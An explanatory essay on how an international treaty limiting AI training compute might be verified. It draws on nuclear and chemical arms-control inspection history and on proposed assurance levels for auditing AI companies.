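# Verifying an international treaty on AI compute with tiers of assurance and on-demand hardware checks

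## What a treaty on AI compute would need to check

A treaty on AI compute would commit states to limit, or at least report, how they use the specialised chips that large AI models depend on. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. No such treaty is in force. In much of the published work, the first parties would be the United States and China. Neither would take the other's word, so one side (the verifier) needs a way to check the conduct of the other (the prover). One approach layers the checks: routine declarations, then cryptographic reports that the verifier can demand from particular chips at a particular moment, then physical inspection. No single document sets out the whole scheme, and its parts come from different authors who had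 different treaty rules in mind.

### Chips, training and inference

The chips are accelerators, processors built to carry out many operations at once. NVIDIA's H100 is a common yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, rates it at 989 trillion operations per second. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, where the power supply, cooling and fast internal cabling let the chips work together on one job.

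Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The draft treaty's definition covers the first long run on bulk data as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Inference is the use of a finished model, as when someone sends a question and the chips compute a reply. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can then run it.

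Most proposals aim at training because a big run ties up an industrial plant, often for months, before the finished model exists. After that, the model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest open models, and Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

### Why compute, and the main doubt about it

The case for controlling compute rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy and hide. Electricity is harder to hide, but it has many uses besides AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists what sets chips apart. Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs big clusters of hardware. It is excludable because a state can withhold chips, which isn't possible with a published method. It is also quantifiable, since an inspector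 can count chips, memory and operations per second. And the supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Training compute does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, calls it "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". The link between compute and capability also weakens every year, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett collects estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model needs 10²⁴ operations today, an equally capable one would need 10²² in a little over four years at the threefold rate, and in under fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations and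 does not restrict it below 10²². Developers could therefore eventually match a model at today's ban threshold without restriction, unless the parties kept lowering both thresholds. They could not lower them for long, because a single H100 running at its peak rate can already perform 10²² operations in about four months.

Two studies suggest that algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability, may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a rebalancing of model size against training data. On that reading, growing compute budgets drove much of what looks like steady progress over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation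 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting it may slow their discovery. If both are right, a cap on compute would partly protect its own threshold by slowing this progress. A treaty that requires only declarations would benefit less, since it lets compute keep growing.

Scher and colleagues do not count on any such brake and would ban some AI research outright. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, accept that no fixed limit will hold indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while states prepare defences against capabilities that will spread anyway.

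A limit on training would also not cover ability gained from longer inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can improve this way with no new training run. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may still need large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

### Four candidate rules

The mildest rule requires states to declare large training runs. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training begins, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The verifier has to establish that the declarations are truthful and that no large run went undeclared, but it does not have to judge whether a run was too big.

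A cap does require that judgement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵, and the remaining two at 10²⁷. The lowest cap would prohibit a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the Scher draft requires states to submit code and data before starting and to wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

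Under a cap, the evidence has to yield a total for each run, and a prover could make that total look small in several ways. It could spread one run over several sites. It could build on an old model, which is why the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. It could also use a number format that lowers the count, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

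Under an inference-only rule, inspectors must check what kind of work chips do rather than how much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes roughly this sort of rule, under which monitored chips may run existing models but may not train on a large scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes connecting 128 chips to one another at full speed but giving the group only a very slow line to the outside. The line can carry text replies but is too slow for gradients, the corrections that chips must exchange when they train a model together. An inspector could then check the cables without examining the code. This method suits only a high training threshold, because 128 chips running at the H100's peak rate could complete 10²⁴ operations in about three months with no outside help, whereas 10²⁷ would take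 them about 250 years.

A halt to training is the strictest rule. If the chips keep serving users, the verifier needs the same evidence as for an inference-only rule, but can no longer ignore small training runs. If the parties distrust the monitoring, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it also gives up the income from inference. A shutdown would be the easiest of these rules to check, at least for chips whose location is known. A stricter rule is therefore not always harder to verify. The duty to declare is less strict, but it is hard to verify because the verifier must show that no undeclared activity took place in data centers that are busy with permitted work.

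### Correct and complete

Under any of these rules, the prover first declares its clusters and what they do. The verifier must then check that the declarations are correct and complete, two terms that come from nuclear inspection. According to its *Verification and other safeguards activities*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state has accounted for its nuclear material and is not carrying out undeclared nuclear activities. The importance of the second check became clear in 1991, when the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995, the agency's Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. Completeness is harder to verify because an inspector can go and look at a declared item but does not know where to look for an undeclared one. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin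 concludes that this problem has no effective solution without a high level of cooperation from the state under inspection.

Baker and colleagues apply this distinction to AI and divide each category in two. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe a run that breaks the rules. Undeclared work can take place on clusters the verifier knows about or on clusters it doesn't. A prover who means to cheat will choose the least risky route, so the regime detects violations only about as well as its weakest check. Small violations along several routes could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check well below the overall threshold, perhaps at half.

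Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the chips instead of the declarations. They reason that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control, which leaves three sub-problems. The table gives their test of success for each and what remains to be done if ordinary checks fail.

| Sub-problem | Test of success | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
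| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored facility violates the agreement | Cut the power to the facility |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities | Stop production at the few plants able to make them |
| Detecting hidden capacity | The verifier finds all existing chips above the threshold and brings them under monitoring | None comparable: nobody can switch off a site they have not found |

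The two schemes differ in places. Baker and colleagues class a secret job on a declared cluster as an incomplete declaration, while Koopmanschap and Barten class it as an escape. Both treat hidden clusters as a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first to become unmanageable as thresholds fall, because a small site looks like any other building. If new chips were successfully accounted for, the search for hidden ones would be a single effort when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten judge only technical feasibility, which leaves out an important question for a treaty between rivals, such as how China would satisfy itself that the United States was enforcing the rules at home.

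### Attestation and spot-checks

An attestation is a report of a device's identity, firmware and configuration, signed by a key inside the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose building it on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a signing key that the owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving a trace. Some attestations also cover the computation itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes attestations that a specific model produced a given output inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from its operator's software.

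In a spot-check, the verifier demands fresh evidence from particular chips at a time the prover cannot predict. A small sample can be effective because the verifier is free to choose it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same idea to past computations. The prover makes claims about its work, and the verifier picks which of them to test. The paper assumes an opponent who exploits every gap and complies only where detection is likely.

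Both tools work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could evade remote attestation if the location of their chips stayed unknown, for example by never installing the necessary firmware. Separately, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, is meant to grade how far a signed response can be trusted.

### A running example

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, gives the example of a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. A run above that threshold would be lawful only if the state had declared it and allowed it to be monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show traces of interference. A joint secretariat would compare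 reports of chip use with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets.

The bargain provides warning and does not limit development. Daley says explicitly that it holds only if both states expect the race to continue and neither believes that a brief lead would bring a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to sign. The two-party form is also a simplification, because chips in other countries could host a run.

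Daley names neither a threshold nor a number of chips. The arithmetic here uses an assumed 1,000,000 declared chips per state, each as fast as an H100. This round number appears in none of the proposals. For scale, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, including 1.12 million it attributes to China.

The height of the threshold determines how small a violation the verifier must be able to find. At peak speed, which real runs do not reach, a state could complete 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days using 1,000 of its million declared chips, or one in a thousand. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same chips about 32 years, and finishing it in four months would require about 100,000 chips, a tenth of the declared stock. Random spot-checks are far more likely to detect the larger diversion. If the state had never declared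 the 1,000 chips, spot-checks could not find them at all, because they sample only declared chips.

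## What arms control has learned about inspections on request

A spot-check on a chip would be a new form of an old treaty right that lets one state demand to see something on another's territory at a time of its choosing. Governments have bargained over that right since the late 1950s. Every agreement had to settle who could ask and how often, how much warning the host received, and what the host could keep covered during the inspection.

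### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the obstacle because analysts could not always tell their seismic signals from those of earthquakes, as Daley notes in his essay for War on the Rocks. The proposed remedy was to send a team to the site of an unexplained event, and the argument narrowed to how many visits each side could demand in a year. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. Moscow withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies".

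After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, believing that Washington would settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number his negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. Kennedy accepted any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a small designated area. Khrushchev also wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious, so the limit would have excluded the events most worth inspecting. For a suspicious event next to a secret military site, he could only hope for some special arrangement.

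In February 1963, William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half, according to a record by CIA director John McCone (State Department, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). If 25 events remained, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit always exposed a test, the chance of discovering a single secret test would be 12% with three inspections and 28% with seven. If there were six secret tests in one year, the chance of discovering at least one would be about 58% with three inspections and 90% with seven. These results fit the opinion of Foster's staff, who thought that the Soviets could probably hide one small test or a few, but not a meaningful series.

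Neither government could determine from such arithmetic which chance was good enough. Official American policy was then to ask for ten inspections, though Foster himself thought six acceptable, and Washington soon settled on seven. Daley interprets both the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to reach an agreement.

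The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Their envoys held ten private meetings in January 1963 and exchanged lists of seismic stations before the Soviet side broke off the talks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily, but London and Washington would not agree to a number until they knew what an inspection would consist of. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, from which either side could draw more flexibly than from an annual one. A contemporary press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said the offer was believed to be 30 inspections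 over seven years.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow meeting records that on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind for which anyone had needed inspections.

### Short-notice visits under the INF Treaty

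In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted many more than seven visits a year under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), each side first listed every missile, launcher and base, and then updated the list every six months. Inspectors had until the treaty's ninetieth day in force to visit the listed sites and check the initial data. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 31 declared facilities on the American side and 133 on the Soviet side.

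After this baseline, each side had a quota of 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in total. The inspecting side chose the site, but only from declared and formerly declared facilities, and missile factories fell under separate rules. With 20 visits spread over 133 Soviet sites, each site had roughly a 15% chance of a visit in the first full year. Closed sites stayed subject to these visits, so the chance fell as the quota shrank.

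The inspecting side had to announce a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, but it did not have to say where the team was going. The treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, required the team leader to name the site by place-name and coordinates after landing, and gave the host nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could then stay for 24 hours, and for eight more if their escorts agreed.

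Much of the protocol limits what inspectors could see. They could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. They could measure anything smaller only from outside. If the host declared that a canister held a missile outside the treaty, inspectors could measure it and use radiation detectors, but could not open it. They could bring cameras but could not use them. The escort took photographs at their request with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Someone from each side signed every measurement. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival, and both sides held a key to the store where it stayed between visits.

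The size rule mattered most because it used physical measurements to determine what inspectors could examine. The US president's message to the Senate, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, presented these inspections as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces outside the treaty, along with sensitive intelligence and defence sites.

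One clause came closer than any of this to a remote spot-check. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to display missiles at a base for longer-range road-mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles into the open. The missiles had to stay there until twelve hours after the request, so that satellites could photograph them and no inspector had to travel. Each side could make six requests a year, and only one base had to comply at a time.

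Both sides used their inspection rights often. Steven Steiner, the American envoy to the treaty's commission, said in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) that the United States had conducted 540 inspections over 13 years and the other parties 311. The State Department's fact sheet gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the others. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet probably lists the combined total as the American figure.

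### Thirteen years at a factory gate

It was easier to verify that the existing missiles had been destroyed than that no more were being built. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Both missiles travelled in closed canisters on similar railcars.

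The negotiators therefore agreed to station inspectors at the gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official history, up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk, watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured every railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and could scan it to find the length and diameter of its contents. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors received matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

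The inspectors made a coarse check of everything that left the plant and an intrusive check of a few items they chose. A cheat could not know which canister they would open, and the Soviet side exposed only eight missiles a year.

The two sides had agreed on a device in principle but still disputed how to run it. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the operation of CargoScan, the American X-ray machine for the railcars. They complained about the storage of its magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and radiation safety, according to another chapter held by the Federation of American Scientists. The American commander answered that the treaty and a later memorandum already authorised its use. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, recounts that a missile left the plant in March while the two sides still disagreed about whether the scanner was ready.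 Secretary of State James Baker protested in person, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty until then. The treaty survived, and the monitoring lasted its full term.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended at midnight on 31 May 2001. The treaty's missile ban had no end date, and the parties then relied on satellites and other "national technical means" to monitor it, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden cruise missile and gave notice of withdrawal. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, since quota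 inspections had covered only declared and formerly declared sites.

### Counting warheads under START and New START

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took over much of the INF regime, as Steiner noted. According to the Arms Control Association, American inspectors stayed on at Votkinsk under START, while Russia never used its option to monitor an American plant. But START capped weapons rather than banning them, and each side could keep 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads (State Department, *START Treaty*). A single SS-20 found after the elimination deadline would have proved a violation of the INF Treaty, whereas a START inspector who saw a missile learned very little until the host declared how many warheads it carried and how many missiles were elsewhere.

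A visit therefore tested one line of a declaration, and confidence in the whole declaration came from the fact that inspectors could have picked any other line. START I allowed 28 quota inspections a year. New START, in force from 5 February 2011, allowed 18, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites that held only undeployed ones. The inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice before landing and named the site after landing. The host then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site.

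At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads before exposing the front of the missile, so the inspectors could count the covered objects but not study their design. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check this with a radiation detector.

New START inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty expired, though its text still provided for 18 visits a year. Both sides suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 inspections, and never resumed them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that the original term ran to February 2021, with room for one extension of up to five years. The parties used all five. Russia withdrew its sites from inspection in August 2022, and in January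 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that this refusal broke the treaty. The next month Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

### Nuclear safeguards and the North Korean refusal

The IAEA inspects on behalf of many states, most of which gain no right to inspect anyone in return. Under its standard safeguards agreement, inspectors on routine inspections follow an agreed schedule and visit only agreed points within declared facilities. The agency gives 24 hours' notice where plutonium or more highly enriched uranium is present and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some routine visits without notice, on the principle of random sampling, and it uses a statistical formula to decide how many items to measure.

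The agency can use special inspections when it doubts that its information is complete. It can ask for access to places outside the declared facilities, but the state has to agree. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the matter urgent and eventually report it to the UN Security Council.

North Korea tested this power in 1993. It had declared that it had separated plutonium only once, and only a small amount. Samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon complex suggested that it had done so several times and had plutonium it hadn't declared. In February the agency asked for a special inspection of two places that it believed held waste from this work. North Korea called them military sites and refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and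 referred the case to the UN Security Council. The agency never carried out the inspection, but its request forced North Korea to either admit inspectors or openly refuse, and other governments could draw conclusions from the refusal. The request carried weight because a physical measurement had contradicted the declaration.

The Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board approved in 1997 partly in response to Iraq and North Korea, widened inspectors' access in states that accept it. "Complementary access" lets inspectors visit other buildings on a nuclear site, and certain places beyond it, on 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours if they are already on the site. The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful for making a bomb, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol also bars the agency from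 using these visits mechanically or systematically, so a regime of constant random checks would need different terms.

### The challenge inspection nobody has asked for

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, grants the strongest right to inspections on request. Any member that suspects a violation can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead.

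The host learns of the destination at least 12 hours before the team lands. After the landing, the host has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, where inspectors start to watch outgoing traffic. The two sides may negotiate the exact perimeter. In the slowest case, the team gets inside 108 hours after landing, which gives the host five days from the first warning. The visit lasts up to 84 hours.

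Once inspectors are inside a site, the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, switch off data displays, restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of relevant substances, or have the inspectors pick a random share of the buildings instead of entering them all. Logging off computers and switching off displays would do little harm to a search for nerve agent, but in a data centre, logging off the computers would prevent inspectors from seeing what they came to check.

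No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Analysts usually attribute this to the political consequences of an open accusation and the fear of retaliation in kind. A cheating state might also remove the evidence in time and be cleared. Governments have had other ways to raise concerns, including bilateral talks and the special missions that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating even if it is never used, but nobody can measure how much. This precedent suggests that states will rarely make requests under a compute treaty if those requests count as accusations, however easy the voting rule makes them. Inspections under INF and New START required no suspicion, and governments carried out hundreds of them.

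### Scoring treaties by how closely they look

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tries to compare such regimes on one scale. It uses Uppsala University's arms control data to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access have a weight of 2.0 each, while automatic triggers for inspection and the share of a weapon's life cycle under verification have a weight of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

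| Agreement | Verification intensity score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (the 2015 Iran nuclear deal) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (agreed surveillance flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, although biological weapons are as dangerous as any on the list. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to political symmetry. The United States and the Soviet Union were equally motivated and able to demand strict checks of each other, whereas treaties among many states tend to have weaker checks.

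That explanation is plausible for the top three but fits the fourth badly, because the Iran deal had several parties and only one of them was inspected. The index also does not test the explanation, since symmetry is not among its six variables. The work came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and its authors chose the weights, which readers can change in an online tool. They conclude that depth of access and firm triggers matter most, but they had already given both variables extra weight. A larger limit is that the index measures a regime's design and not its use. New START scored 56.84 for an inspection right that neither side could exercise after March 2020.

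Wan and colleagues expect that reporting duties and checks triggered by specified events will be feasible for AI, but that deep access to models and training data will be much harder to obtain or justify. The symmetry argument would favour a treaty between two states with comparable stocks of chips. Daley doubts that the analogy with nuclear arms control extends that far, because some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race may offer no such basis. He therefore borrows the methods of arms control but not its strategic logic.

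### What carries over to chips

Much of the procedure would transfer to a compute treaty with little change. The treaty could begin with a declared inventory and a baseline inspection of every listed data centre. It could let the verifier name the site after its team has landed, and keep requests free of any accusation. Just as both sides in arms inspections receive the same photograph, a host could see and keep a copy of every report that its chips send out. Daley asks for a property of this kind, called filterability, which would let the host confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He regards it as conjecture whether compute monitoring can achieve that against a determined state.

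The first difficulty is the number of objects. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), while the running example has a million declared chips on each side. Ten inspectors working around the clock at one minute per chip would check 14,400 in a 24-hour visit. Twenty such visits a year would cover 288,000 chips, less than a third of one side's stock, and would establish only that the chips were there. Human inspectors can cover buildings, but for individual chips the better precedent is the opened roof at the missile base, where the host had to show something by a deadline and nobody crossed a border. A request of that sort takes almost no effort to send, so the haggling over three or seven inspections need not recur in the same form. Khrushchev's complaint about spies could recur, however, because a long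 series of small answers may reveal how a laboratory works.

Chips also have many lawful uses, so finding one does not prove a violation. After 1991 a complete SS-20 missile was illegal wherever it stood, so seeing one was enough. The same computing cluster, however, may serve commercial customers, permitted research and military intelligence. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large computing clusters between the two. They are big, fixed and use a lot of power, like silos, but forbidden activity inside them looks much like permitted activity.

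A chip can also change its task in seconds. Nine hours between naming a site and the team's arrival gave a host little time to hide missiles, particularly once the host had to freeze all movement. But a data centre operator could save a forbidden training run to disk, start a lawful job on the same chips, and resume the run after the inspectors left. Notice periods from nuclear treaties would therefore be useless for detecting forbidden computation while it is running. The verifier needs either to make demands with almost no warning or to have a record of past work that the operator cannot alter.

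Nuclear inspectors can find evidence of past activity in physical samples. They can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and traces of plutonium contradicted North Korea's declaration. No comparable measurement exists for a processor, which looks the same after a forbidden run as after a permitted one. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) makes a related point about AI in weapons, where algorithms run without obvious visible markers. A chip will carry evidence of its past work only if someone designs it to, and both sides have to trust the design.

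Mittelsteadt also cites the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who asked that verification detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheat its benefit. In 1963 Foster's staff could tolerate missing a test or two because developing a new weapon took a series of tests, and each further test was another chance to catch the cheat. A forbidden AI model may need only one completed training run, so the verifier of a compute treaty would have to repeat its checks before that run ends. A long run would give it time to do so.

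## The tiers of assurance and what moves a site from one to the next

How far a verifier can trust a check depends on who supplied the evidence and how much dishonesty the check accounts for. An operator's usage report may satisfy a verifier that worries only about clerical mistakes, but it offers little assurance against a state that has planned a deception for years. A tier of assurance specifies the access and methods behind a finding, and the kinds of deception those methods could still miss.

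### Four levels designed for companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, whether or not it favours the company. Auditors could reach a high assurance level while concluding that a company's safeguards are very poor. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can expose mistakes and negligence, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also aim to expose deliberate deception. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

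| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Use of several model versions from outside; a few internal documents; company statements | Partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; compute allocation records; staff interviews | Full view of all models, training data and compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice visits to facilities |
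| Methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and compute; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams |
| Can detect | Glaring gaps and basic safety failures | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
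| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or chip supply chains; collusion among several parties | Wholly new evasion methods; unknown flaws in long-used cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness (January 2026 estimate) | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

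The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two upper levels were based on significant investment beginning soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Company auditing has moved slowly since then. In late September, executives of six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement giving the companies until the end of December to hire the auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for internal controls. The reported terms do not mention a level of assurance. Companies that are still choosing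 an auditor at the end of 2026 are unlikely to reach AAL-3 early in 2027, so the date for AAL-4 also looks optimistic.

### From AAL-3 to AAL-4

Compute accounting means tracking chips closely enough that declared jobs explain all their activity. An AAL-3 auditor could use it to report that there was no undisclosed training run above an agreed threshold. A compute treaty needs almost exactly this finding, but the finding holds only if the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party, who expects the company to exploit every opening, still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Both parties to a treaty between rivals are likely to be that sceptical.

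AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced adversary who is trying to cheat, so the auditors examine the monitoring system as well as the company. Hardware attestation reduces their dependence on the operator's software. Laboratories take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and inspectors arrive without warning. Several audit teams work with no shared dependencies, so one corrupted team or faulty tool cannot compromise every audit. Other specialists attack the verification system to find its weaknesses, and insiders can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared compute.

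Completeness remains difficult even then. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard with a small change. A treaty that only requires states to declare large training runs avoids much of this problem, because copying a finished model uses no training compute.

However, the cost estimate looks low for a treaty. Several million dollars a year for the million declared chips in the running example is only a few dollars per chip per year, and Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounts may require a separate sensor or network monitor for every chip.

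### When the audited party is a state

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that cooperation between the United States and China may eventually require it. But they focus on companies, largely in Western countries, and leave aside the political and cultural problems of extending audits to China.

A company answers to courts, regulators and investors, and the law may protect an employee who exposes a fraud. But a state controls its own courts and police, and it can watch its employees' communications. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that relevant staff regularly visit a building that the verifier secures. All visits would be the same length, so the host could not identify whistleblowers by how long they stayed. A state might still choose accomplices loyal enough to stay silent.

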